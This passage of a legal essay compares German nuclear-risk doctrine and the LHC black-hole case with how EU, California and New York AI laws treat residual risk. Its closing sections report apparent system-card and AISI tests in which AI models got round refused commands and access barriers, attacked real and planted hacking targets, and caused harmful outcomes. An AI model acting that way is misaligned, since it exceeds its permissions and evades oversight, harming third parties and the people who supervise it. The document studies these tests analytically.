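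Parliament adopted most of this reasoning in the Thirteenth Amendment, by 513 votes to 79. When the amendment came into force on 6 August 2011, eight reactors permanently lost the right to produce electricity. The others received individual closing dates between 2015 and 31 December 2022. Parliament provided no compensation for the companies, reasoning that they had already recovered the cost of the reactors.

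E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the amendment before the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it on 6 December 2016. The court held that parliament could speed up the phase-out after Fukushima without new findings about the dangers of German reactors. Because the technology carried such high risks, parliament could give weight to an event that had changed only public awareness. The companies won on two narrower points: the amendment had made some of the 2002 electricity quotas unusable, and it provided no compensation for certain investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension. Parliament had to remedy both, but it did not have to let the reactors run longer.

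An authority has less freedom than parliament. At Brunsbüttel, the Federal Office needed scientific reasons for the aircraft and the amount of kerosene it assumed, whereas parliament could end an industry because citizens no longer wanted to bear a known risk. Parliament presumably has this freedom only when it makes the law stricter. If the public stopped worrying about reactors, parliament could permit them again, but under the Kalkar decision its duty to protect life would still require that harm be practically excluded.

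### Rejection, or acceptance for another decade

On one reading, the Thirteenth Amendment rejected residual risk. The official reasons for the bill present Fukushima as the end of nuclear energy in Germany. Parliament had no proof that any particular reactor failed the test of section 7, and its own safety experts had praised the plants. If the reactors were still safe enough for a licence, parliament was refusing to accept the risk that remains even when a reactor qualifies for one.

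Kersten considers this only half true and calls the amendment a "delayed acceleration". He argues that if the risk was too great, parliament should have closed every reactor at once. Instead it accepted the risk until 2022 and called nuclear power a "bridging technology" on the way to renewable energy. The government also promised "absolute priority" for nuclear safety, a phrase that makes sense only while reactors are running. Kersten thinks such wording makes the remaining risk disappear from political debate. Closing the German plants would not remove the risk entirely either, since there were 143 nuclear power plants across Europe.

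He nevertheless considers the delay constitutional. Parliament may weigh the risk of reactors against security of supply, energy prices and the climate, and may conclude that a gradual exit is better than an immediate one. Josef Maas had asked for this comparison in the 1970s, though he wanted a court to require it.

A rough calculation suggests how much risk parliament accepted. The nine remaining reactors could each run for at most about eleven and a half more years, or about 100 reactor-years in total. If we assume, purely for illustration, one severe accident per million reactor-years, the chance of at least one was about 1 in 10,000. If each reactor were ten times less safe, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000, so anyone who had lost confidence in the experts' estimates after Fukushima had reason to consider ten years a long time.

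Both readings are compatible with the Kalkar decision, because it separates the choice to use nuclear power from the conditions for a licence. In 2011 parliament reversed the choice but left the conditions unchanged. In the Brunsbüttel case, the legal boundary of residual risk moved, because a licence now had to cover an attack that authorities had once thought too improbable. Fukushima did not move that boundary, but it led parliament to decide that citizens should no longer have to bear the residual risk after a long transition period.

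Parliament extended that period slightly during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, allowing the last three reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, to run past the end of 2022. They shut down on 15 April 2023.

### The casks that remain

Disputes continued after nuclear generation ended because the spent fuel is still there. At Brunsbüttel, nine casks were already in the storage hall when the Schleswig court annulled the hall's licence. According to a Schleswig-Holstein state parliament document, the state's environment ministry ordered the operator to obtain licensed storage without delay. The operator could apply for a new licence for the hall or for permission to move the fuel to another hall nearby.

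It applied for a new licence on 16 November 2015. BASE, the federal office now responsible for storage licences, later also dealt with an application to keep 20 casks in the existing hall for five years (BASE 2020). BASE's environmental assessment of 26 September 2025, *Standort-Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel*, still concerned the 2015 application.

The neighbour had won his case, but the court could not remove the fuel. The refusal rule from the Kalkar decision works well for a reactor that nobody has built, because refusing the licence prevents the danger from arising. But spent fuel has to be stored somewhere, so refusing to license one hall protects people only if a safer place is available.

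In 2021 parliament wrote the executive's prerogative over protection against attacks into the Atomic Energy Act, and the courts continue to respect it. In April 2024 the Bavarian Higher Administrative Court (Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2024) decided a suit to make the authority withdraw or revoke a storage licence. The dispute again concerned the A380 and armour-piercing weapons, as well as armed military aircraft. The court held that the prerogative covers both the choice of attacks that a storage hall must withstand and the decision in each case on what counts as residual risk. A neighbour who wants to repeat the success at Brunsbüttel therefore has to find a gap in the investigation, such as an aircraft that nobody examined.

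## 2010: the Large Hadron Collider case and catastrophes without precedent

In the reactor cases, everybody agreed that nuclear fuel can kill and argued only about whether operators could contain it. In 2008 a German citizen living in Zürich asked the courts to act because she feared that the Large Hadron Collider, about 220 kilometres away, would produce a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this danger did not exist. Nobody could estimate its probability from past accidents, because there had been none, and a first accident would leave no survivors to learn from it.

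The accelerator was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. It belongs to CERN, a particle physics research organisation that Germany and 19 other states then supported. The machine sends two beams of protons in opposite directions round a 27-kilometre tunnel, almost at the speed of light, and makes them collide. It was designed to reach collision energies of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), seven times what the nearest rival could reach.

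According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the attraction between such small particles is far too weak to form a black hole. But some newer theories assume that space has extra dimensions, and under some of these the collider might produce tiny black holes. Otto Rössler, a professor at Tübingen known for his work on chaos theory, calculated that they might grow and destroy the Earth a little more than five years after the first collisions at full energy. KET, the committee of German particle physicists, rejected his warning in *Der LHC ist sicher* ("The LHC is safe", 2008). That summer, the research service of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, also wrote a paper for members of parliament about the fears.

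### Why the complaint failed

CERN has immunity from the courts of its member states, and a Swiss court had dismissed a suit for that reason. The woman therefore sued the Federal Republic. She wanted the government to use its means under international law, such as its vote in CERN's council, to limit the collider to energies that older accelerators had reached. The limit was to last until somebody had refuted the warning by experiment or observation.

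The administrative court in Cologne refused the applicant an interim order in September 2008. The higher administrative court in Münster, which had once referred the Kalkar case, rejected her appeal. It found the danger insufficiently probable and held that the government had investigated the risk properly and could decide not to intervene.

Her constitutional complaint failed on 18 February 2010. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) accepted that she need not wait for the main proceedings, which were unlikely to finish before the collider reached the energy she feared. But it considered the complaint inadmissible because she had not shown that a violation of her right to life was even possible. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), an AFP news report, translates the reason as her inability to give a "coherent account" of how the disaster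 would happen.

The order carries less weight than the Kalkar decision because a full senate of the Court decided Kalkar, whereas a chamber of three judges declined to accept this complaint. The chamber saw no question of fundamental importance because it thought the Kalkar and Mülheim-Kärlich decisions had already settled the standards. It still explained at some length how those standards apply to a catastrophe without precedent.

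### The test for an apocalyptic harm

The chamber concluded from the inverse rule of police law that any possible "apocalyptic" consequence of a scientific project must be practically excluded according to the state of science and technology. In the Kalkar decision, the Court had found this threshold in the Atomic Energy Act. The chamber cited no statute that prescribed it for a collider and relied on the duty to protect. If this reasoning is right, the science-based tier can apply to an extreme harm even where parliament has not chosen it.

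The chamber then distinguished two kinds of warning. If a catastrophe is a comprehensible possibility that scientists discuss, or that experts at least cannot fully exclude, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in creating the risk, it must abstain. But if the chain of causes is purely hypothetical and established science gives no reasonable ground for doubting safety, the danger is only residual risk. The state does not have to disprove isolated warnings or even investigate them more closely.

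Read literally, the first category would have included Rössler's black holes, since physicists had discussed them in order to reject them. The word "comprehensible" (nachvollziehbar) excludes them, because it requires that somebody be able to follow the steps from the experiment to the harm and find them compatible with what the field has established. A warning that scientists have discussed but found contradictory does not give the state a reason to act.

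The complainant did not meet this requirement. She distrusted the laws of physics in general, but the judges expected her to respond, at an adequate professional level, to the attempts to refute her claims. She also relied on ideas, including an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or even outlined. The judges found her reasoning circular because she inferred that the experiment was dangerous from the disasters she thought it might cause.

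The size of the feared harm did not help her. If an authority had to act on every prediction of doom, however unsupported, it could not separate relevant warnings from "prophecies", and an opponent could stop any experiment by inventing a suitable disaster. The inverse rule applies only after somebody has coherently described how the harm could happen. This requirement deals with the rule's weakness when the possible harm is the death of all humanity.

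The chamber distinguished the case from the nuclear cases, in which radioactivity was undoubtedly lethal and the question was whether technology could control it. In the collider case, the existence of the hazard was in dispute. The citizen who warned of a black hole first had to show that a hazard existed, whereas a reactor applicant has to show that harm is practically excluded.

This is harder to reconcile with the Wyhl judgment, which required authorities to consider "merely theoretical" calculations and harm they could not rule out because they knew too little. The chamber cited that judgment but did not discuss the tension. Perhaps the best explanation is that theory at Wyhl had to fill gaps in knowledge about a known hazard, such as a steel vessel full of radioactive material. Even so, the order seems to require more of the person giving the warning than Wyhl did, and a dispute about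 AI could depend on which case it resembles more.

### What the minority and the majority claimed

The chamber applied the executive assessment prerogative from nuclear law to basic research. The government therefore had to consider the minority's view but did not have to follow it.

On the evidence before the Court, even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had yet refuted their models. Those models depended on many uncertain premises, which most scientists who had studied the question ruled out. The two positions were therefore not rival estimates of equal weight. An equally small minority that had calculated a probability from accepted premises would have had a stronger claim to attention.

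The judges also refused to treat an unrefuted theory as an objective doubt about the government's assessment. Physicists constantly disagree about the foundations of their subject, and if every unrefuted theory could stop an experiment, no experiments could take place. The government may rely on knowledge that has proved reliable, even if it is only the "approximate knowledge" of the Kalkar decision.

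### The evidence from cosmic rays

Physicists' main reason for confidence came from astronomy. Cosmic rays, which are fast-moving particles from space, hit the Earth all the time. If the collider's collisions could destroy a planet, similar collisions should have done so long ago.

To compare cosmic-ray collisions with those in the LHC, physicists calculate the energy available when a cosmic-ray proton hits a proton at rest. They estimate it by multiplying twice the ray's energy by a proton's rest energy, about 10<sup>9</sup> electronvolts, and taking the square root. For a ray of 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts, this is the square root of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or about 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), the same as a collision in the LHC.

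In *Bewertung der Sicherheit von Teilchenkollisionen am LHC*, the German version of CERN's 2008 safety report, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues estimate that about 250,000 cosmic rays of at least this energy hit the Earth every second, or more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> over 4.5 billion years. They expected about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions in each of the collider's two main detectors over its planned life, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth alone. For all the stars in the visible universe, they estimate the equivalent of about 10<sup>31</sup> programmes.

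The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from these numbers, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Cosmic-ray collisions also differ from those in the collider. A black hole produced by a cosmic ray would keep most of the ray's speed and might fly straight through the Earth. In the collider, two protons meet head-on and their motion largely cancels out, so a black hole might be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

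Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, tried to close this gap. The American law professor Eric Johnson retraces their steps in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of the litigation. Giddings and Mangano first assumed that the black holes were stable and calculated how fast they would grow. With seven dimensions of space and time, the Earth would last at least six billion years, by which time the Sun will probably have engulfed it. With five, the minimum was only 300,000 years.

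Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for stars dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Neutron stars are extremely dense, but their magnetic fields can slow cosmic rays so much that the collisions become weaker than those in the collider. White dwarfs, the compact remains of ordinary stars, are less dense and often have strong fields too, but they found eight white dwarfs with suitable mass, age and magnetic field. If cosmic rays produced dangerous black holes, these stars should no longer exist.

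The physicists also doubted that a black hole would survive long enough to grow. Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974 that black holes lose mass through radiation, and that small ones do so fastest, but nobody had observed this radiation. Ellis and colleagues argued, independently of Hawking's prediction, that if colliding particles can form a tiny black hole, quantum mechanics allows it to decay into such particles again. The English original, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), concludes that microscopic black holes present "no conceivable danger".

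### Johnson's objection

Johnson thought it very unlikely that the collider would destroy the Earth. But he argued that judges had no good reason to trust the physicists' assurances as fully as the physicists did. He wanted courts to examine how an assessment came about: how new the theory was, how often similar assessments had failed, and what the experts stood to gain. Judges can do this without deciding a question of physics.

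The history gave him some material, because the main argument about black holes had changed twice within ten years.

| Year | Main safety argument | Later difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Accelerators are too weak to produce black holes | In 2001 physicists calculated that, with extra dimensions, the LHC might produce one every second |
| 2003 | Black holes would evaporate at once | In 2004 William Unruh, an authority on the theory, co-wrote a paper calling evaporation an open question |
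| 2008 | Black holes would grow too slowly, or would already have destroyed eight known white dwarfs | The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga questioned the model and the assumed minimum size of the black holes |

Johnson's description of the first two arguments as abandoned is too strong for the second, because the 2008 report still relied on evaporation and added the white dwarfs in case evaporation failed. Unruh himself said that physics would have to be very "weird" for black holes not to evaporate. Several arguments are also safer than one. If each of three arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. A shared fault would raise that chance, as with the reactor's emergency pumps, and the same small community had produced and checked all three arguments.

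Two earlier reports assessed the fear that a collider on Long Island might turn the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical dense form of matter. Both contained plain mistakes. One team concluded that the machine could safely run for 500 million years. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that the team's calculations showed only that disaster was unlikely early in that period, and were compatible with a high probability of disaster over the whole of it. The other team put an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the risk of destroying the planet and called this a comfortable margin. After Kent's criticism, it revised the limit to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew its judgement about what was acceptable.

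Mistakes of this kind matter most when the stated risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert's figure applies only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experts state a risk of 1 in a billion, their argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated risk. Even if the experts lowered their figure to 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

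Johnson mentions the share of papers in a medical database that journals later retracted, about 6 in 100,000, as a minimum for the chance of a flaw. But a flawed safety paper doesn't make a collider dangerous, so the formula's result also depends on the risk that would remain without the paper. Nobody knows that risk, and other evidence may make it extremely small. The formula is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 1 in a billion, but it doesn't show that the real risk is high.

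Johnson's point about conflicts of interest is harder to answer. All five members of the 2008 safety group, including Mangano, worked in CERN's theory division, and CERN had already granted Giddings a visiting position when he and Mangano wrote their paper. Johnson remarks that a drug company could not market a medicine on the word of its own employees. The conclusions also became firmer as they moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", the safety group found no conceivable danger, and CERN's scientific policy committee excluded any possibility of danger.

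### The answer the Court would probably give

The chamber did not discuss who had written the safety reports, so its answer to Johnson has to be inferred from the rest of its reasoning. It would presumably reply to the general point that experts make mistakes by saying that this is true of all science and that the order already allows for it. If every argument may contain an error, that possibility gives an authority no reason to stop one experiment rather than another. Johnson accepts part of this, since he warns that unlimited scepticism would let opponents halt any research that laypeople cannot follow.

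The warning would no longer have been purely hypothetical if somebody had identified a specific mistake, for example by showing that the masses assigned to the eight white dwarfs were wrong and that the remaining arguments could not exclude a disaster. Plaga's paper came closer to this than Rössler's work, because it criticised particular assumptions and proposed raising the collider's energy gradually. Giddings and Mangano answered his first argument within 19 days but, by Johnson's account, did not respond to the second. The order does not mention Plaga, and it is unclear how the judges would have classified his paper.

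The Court could answer concerns about conflicts of interest by pointing to the government's own duties. Under the order, the state must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and have experts assess the risk, and it has a heightened responsibility when it enters unknown territory. A government that merely accepted the operator's report would arguably breach this duty. In the Brunsbüttel case, a gap in the investigation was enough to annul a licence. In the collider case, the Münster court had found no sign that the government had overlooked a relevant scenario.

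Still, the chamber was less demanding than that comparison suggests. The woman had complained that the government adopted the majority's view without examining it, and the judges dismissed this as raising no specific constitutional issue. They did not ask how independent the majority was. Under their test, a warning must also meet the professional standards of the field, but the people best able to give one may depend on the experiment for their careers. If they keep quiet, a real hazard can look like an isolated fear. An independent review, with one team assigned to look for a disaster, would have reduced this problem without requiring anyone to prove absolute safety.

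The order did not delay the collider. KIT's *Collisions at Highest Energies* (2010) announced regular operation at 7 TeV, half the design energy, from 30 March. The collider reached 13 TeV in 2015, and the five years in Rössler's estimate have long passed. Years of safe operation count against his calculation but cannot exclude a black hole that needs 300,000 years to grow.

A judge in Cologne later suggested something close to an independent review. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *German Court Calls for Collider Safety Conference* (2011), a critics' account of a three-hour hearing, Rössler debated two scientists representing CERN. The presiding judge, Hans-Martin Niemeier, then said it should be possible to discuss the 2003 and 2008 safety reports at a conference.

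## 2024 to 2026: which tier AI laws use

No statute set a safety standard for the collider, so the Constitutional Court had to rely on the state's duty to protect. AI developers in Europe are covered by a statute, the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024 as a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Act often refers to the "state of the art". That phrase means the middle tier of the Kalkar decision in German technical safety law, but it has no such fixed meaning in EU law, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets EU terms independently of national ones. Placing AI laws on the German scale therefore helps to compare how much their wording demands, but not to predict how a court would rule.

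### High-risk systems

The Act's most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI component that keeps a machine safe. Under Article 8, these systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" (European Commission, *Article 8*). *Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz (AI Act)* (2024), a fact sheet from the agency BIOPRO, gives the German wording as "allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik".

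This phrase looks contradictory to a German administrative lawyer, because "allgemein anerkannt" (generally recognised) belongs to the lowest tier and "Stand der Technik" (state of the art) to the middle one, which does not require general recognition. Whether a developer must adopt a proven test that only two competitors use therefore depends on which half of the phrase prevails.

Article 8 probably lies between the two tiers, closer to the lower one, because the words "generally acknowledged" would otherwise have no function. The Commission's summary mentions the "latest developments in AI technology", which suggests the middle tier, but the Commission says its summaries are not binding. The words "taking into account" weaken the standard further. A commentary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, treats Article 8 as principles for interpreting the requirements in later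 articles.

Article 9 requires a provider to manage the system's risks throughout its life, starting with those that are known or reasonably foreseeable, and to reduce the residual risk to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". "Residual risk" is broader here than in the Kalkar decision because it covers any risk that remains after the provider's own measures, even if the provider did not take all the necessary ones. The provider is also the first to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

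Read alone, this could work like the refusal rule for reactors. A provider that has done everything possible and still faces an unacceptable risk could not lawfully sell the system. Two other clauses in Article 9 make that reading less likely. One requires design to eliminate or reduce risks only as far as "technically feasible". The other limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. A hazard that nobody knows how to reduce might then fall outside Article 9, whereas in nuclear law it would be a reason to refuse the licence. A court could avoid this odd result by pointing out that a warning to users nearly always reduces a risk a little.

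None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amendment did not change the standard. Article 8 has the same wording as before in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*.

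### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that can write software, plan and use tools. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It applies the state of the art to how the provider tests the model but leaves open how safe the model must be.

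The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills part of this gap. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind its Safety and Security chapter, which the Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary minimum standard of practice. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but adherence is not conclusive evidence.

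The chapter's glossary has three levels of its own. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at a given time. This resembles the lowest Kalkar tier, but with very few practitioners. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A handful of competitors could therefore settle the accepted practice among themselves, whereas an official judging a circular saw could consult a whole trade.

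The glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". This is close to the middle tier, because it does not require general acceptance. Including research sets the standard a little higher, but the forefront still consists of what somebody has already developed.

The third term, "appropriate", comes closest to the science-based tier. A measure is appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which may require methods beyond the state of the art. The signatories accept that they will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also recognise the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, which recalls the Wyhl judgment. The principle has only a modest effect in the Code,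 where providers should consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks.

Under the Code, mitigations are meant to make the risk acceptable, and each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A lawyer could argue from the word "appropriate" that the Code requires the measures that are necessary, as section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act does, but a company with lax criteria would still need fewer of them.

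It is also unclear who determines the state of the art. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to identify it or settle competing claims. They argue that it should be decided through scientific discussion that includes independent experts, not by provider practice alone. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, would then formally assess the results with the help of a scientific panel.

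This proposal would make it harder for companies to set their own standard, but it would not turn "state of the art" into the science-based tier. Eder and colleagues suggest that a measure should qualify only if it is available, meaning technically feasible and not merely aspirational. This is a sensible reading of "state of the art", since a method nobody has can hardly be part of it. But a state-of-the-art requirement read this way could not oblige a developer to prove alignment while no method of proof exists. For reactors, by contrast, the Constitutional Court refused to let feasibility limit the duty.

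### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Companies that sign the Code must always consider four kinds of systemic risk. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Code lists misalignment as a possible cause. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and may also include the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. It can therefore define the tiers for loss of control by capability alone, without measuring alignment.

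The company then applies these tiers with a safety margin, which must allow for tests that underestimate the model and safeguards that fail or are subverted. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must make it acceptable before it continues to develop, release or use the model. This refusal rule has no exception for cases where nobody can yet build the necessary measures. As written, it is about as strict as the rule in the Kalkar decision. The main difference is that the company applies it to itself, using criteria it wrote.

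The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also allows a comparison that section 7 would not. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older reference model if the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks, the company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm, and no known difference makes it materially riskier. The older model can qualify because it was on the market before the Code appeared, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The comparison spares the company some duties, such as giving outside evaluators access after release.

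The company must still send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. If better evaluation methods later cast serious doubt on the reasoning, the company must revise the report, even for a model already in use. This duty resembles the dynamic protection that the Constitutional Court valued in open wording.

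The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the full version may follow up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim report arrives without delay. The Code does not require the Office's agreement before release. The Act allows the Commission to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Commission must first find the problem.

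### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control and thereby contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

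That phrase points to the lowest tier, but SB 53 does not make even that tier binding. The law sets no level of safety and only requires a developer to describe its approach to such practices. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers an incentive to promise little, though publication partly counters it because outsiders can compare the promises.

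New York came closer to setting a required level of safety. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have decided what was unreasonable regardless of what the developer had promised. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that it be amended to bring it close to California's approach, and the amended law appears to rely on published frameworks instead of that prohibition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

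### The science-based test in product liability

The wording of the highest tier does appear in a law that covers AI, but as a defence for manufacturers. The EU's Product Liability Directive of October 2024 makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software. A manufacturer is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

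Section 9(1) no. 3 of the new German Product Liability Act translates this as the "objektiver Stand der Wissenschaft und Technik", which is almost the same phrase as in the Atomic Energy Act. The wording comes from the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), parliament changed only the section on disclosing evidence, and the Act applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

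"Objective" means that the manufacturer's own knowledge does not matter. The Austrian Supreme Court (OGH) explained in 2010, for the parallel Austrian defence, that the highest state of science and technology at the time counts, provided that the knowledge was accessible at all. It does not matter what a competent engineer in the trade has to know, or whether the particular manufacturer had access to the latest research.

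Suppose an AI assistant deletes a family's photographs, a kind of loss the new German Act covers, after its developer ran every test its competitors run. The developer's defence fails if a university had published a test that would have revealed the fault, even if no company was using it. If no such test existed anywhere, the defence may succeed, and the family bears the loss. A gap in knowledge can therefore protect a manufacturer from liability, whereas the same gap could lead to refusal of a reactor licence.

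The new Act narrows the defence by changing the relevant date. As long as a manufacturer can still update the product, that date is when the product leaves its control, or when the harm occurs if the manufacturer still has control then. The Bundesregierung concludes in its reasons for the bill that manufacturers must keep following science and fix defects that become detectable later. A developer that runs its model on its own servers usually keeps control, so if a test that can detect a defect is published a year after release, it counts against the developer for any later harm from that defect.

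The defence may also fail if the general risk of a defect was known, even if nobody could have found the defect in the particular product. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, denied an earlier version of the defence to a drinks company whose returnable bottle had burst. It was well known that such bottles can crack, although perhaps nobody could have found the fine crack in that one. If courts applied this reasoning to AI, a developer could not argue in its defence that no test would have revealed the misalignment of its particular model, because scientists already know that models can be misaligned. This is an inference, and the injured person would still have to prove that the model was defective.

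German law removes the defence for one technology, genetic engineering. Manufacturers of approved products containing genetically modified organisms are liable even for defects from the genetic engineering that nobody could have discovered. The Bundesregierung justifies this by the possibility of harm that no one could foresee when the product was developed. AI systems that acquire new abilities after release could also cause such harm, but the Act leaves their developers the defence.

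Liability also gives outsiders a way to obtain evidence. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant material, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A&O Shearman mention source code and training data as material that a court-appointed expert could examine while the other side waits. But this happens only after somebody has been harmed, and compensation is of little use if the harm is so large that the developer cannot pay or nobody is left to sue.

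### Approval before release

None of these laws requires a public authority to license an AI system merely because it is highly capable. The nearest equivalent is the third-party assessment of AI in ordinary products. Under Article 6(1), as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must pass a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on the market, as some medical devices must. An independent body examines the product, but it applies the practice-based wording of Article 8. Providers of most other high-risk systems will assess their own systems.

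| Rule | Operative words | Closest tier | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 8 | "generally acknowledged state of the art" | Between the two lower tiers | Independent body examines some products, most other providers assess themselves |
| AI Act, Article 55 | tools "reflecting the state of the art" | State of the art, for evaluations only | No approval |
| Code of Practice | "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" | State of the art | Company judges the risk and reports to the AI Office |
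| California, SB 53 | "industry-consensus best practices" | None binding | Developer publishes its framework and a report on the model |
| German Product Liability Act | "objektiver Stand der Wissenschaft und Technik" | State of science and technology, as a defence | No approval |

Authorities therefore mostly act once a system is in use. The German law implementing the AI Act (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the financial regulator BaFin the market surveillance authority for certain AI systems in finance. A market surveillance authority can investigate a product and have it withdrawn, but it needs grounds. Unlike a reactor operator, an AI developer can usually go ahead when the evidence about its model is inconclusive, and the authority has to show why it should be stopped.

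## 2025 and 2026: what can be shown about an AI system's alignment

An authority that had to license a highly capable AI model in late 2026 could draw on four kinds of evidence. Testers put the model in difficult situations and record what it does, read the reasoning it writes down before it acts, and examine its internal computations with interpretability tools. The developer can then combine the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Any of these may reveal that a model is misaligned, but it is harder to say what the authority may conclude if they reveal nothing.

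### Behavioural tests

A developer usually publishes its test results in a "system card". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released on 3 September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, a command the model issues is refused on safety grounds, and testers watch whether the model gives up, looks for a safer way or tries again. In another, the model gets hacking exercises that are nearly impossible to solve, with an easier target planted outside the assigned task. OpenAI added the second test because, during similar exercises, earlier models had attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

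| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a refused command | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The improvement is large, and Astra cannot have learned the answers to the first two tests in training, because OpenAI built those tests afterwards. The results are good evidence that Astra respects restrictions more reliably than Sol did in situations like these, but weaker evidence about other situations. OpenAI added a warning to the card on 9 September that an attack rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

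The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious steps against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. A tester who had used only the more explicit instructions would have thought the model much safer. AISI also looked for sabotage of AI safety research and found none, but it noted that its tests covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour.

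### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times, independently, and observe no failures. If the model fails with probability p in each run, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup>, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 10,000. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000.

A popular model might handle a million requests a day, and at the upper bound about 300 of them would fail. The true rate may be much lower, perhaps zero, but 10,000 tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 3 million runs without a failure, and lowering it to one a year would take more than a billion. Most failures would be harmless or easy to correct, but if a single failure could be catastrophic, no feasible number of runs would be enough by itself.

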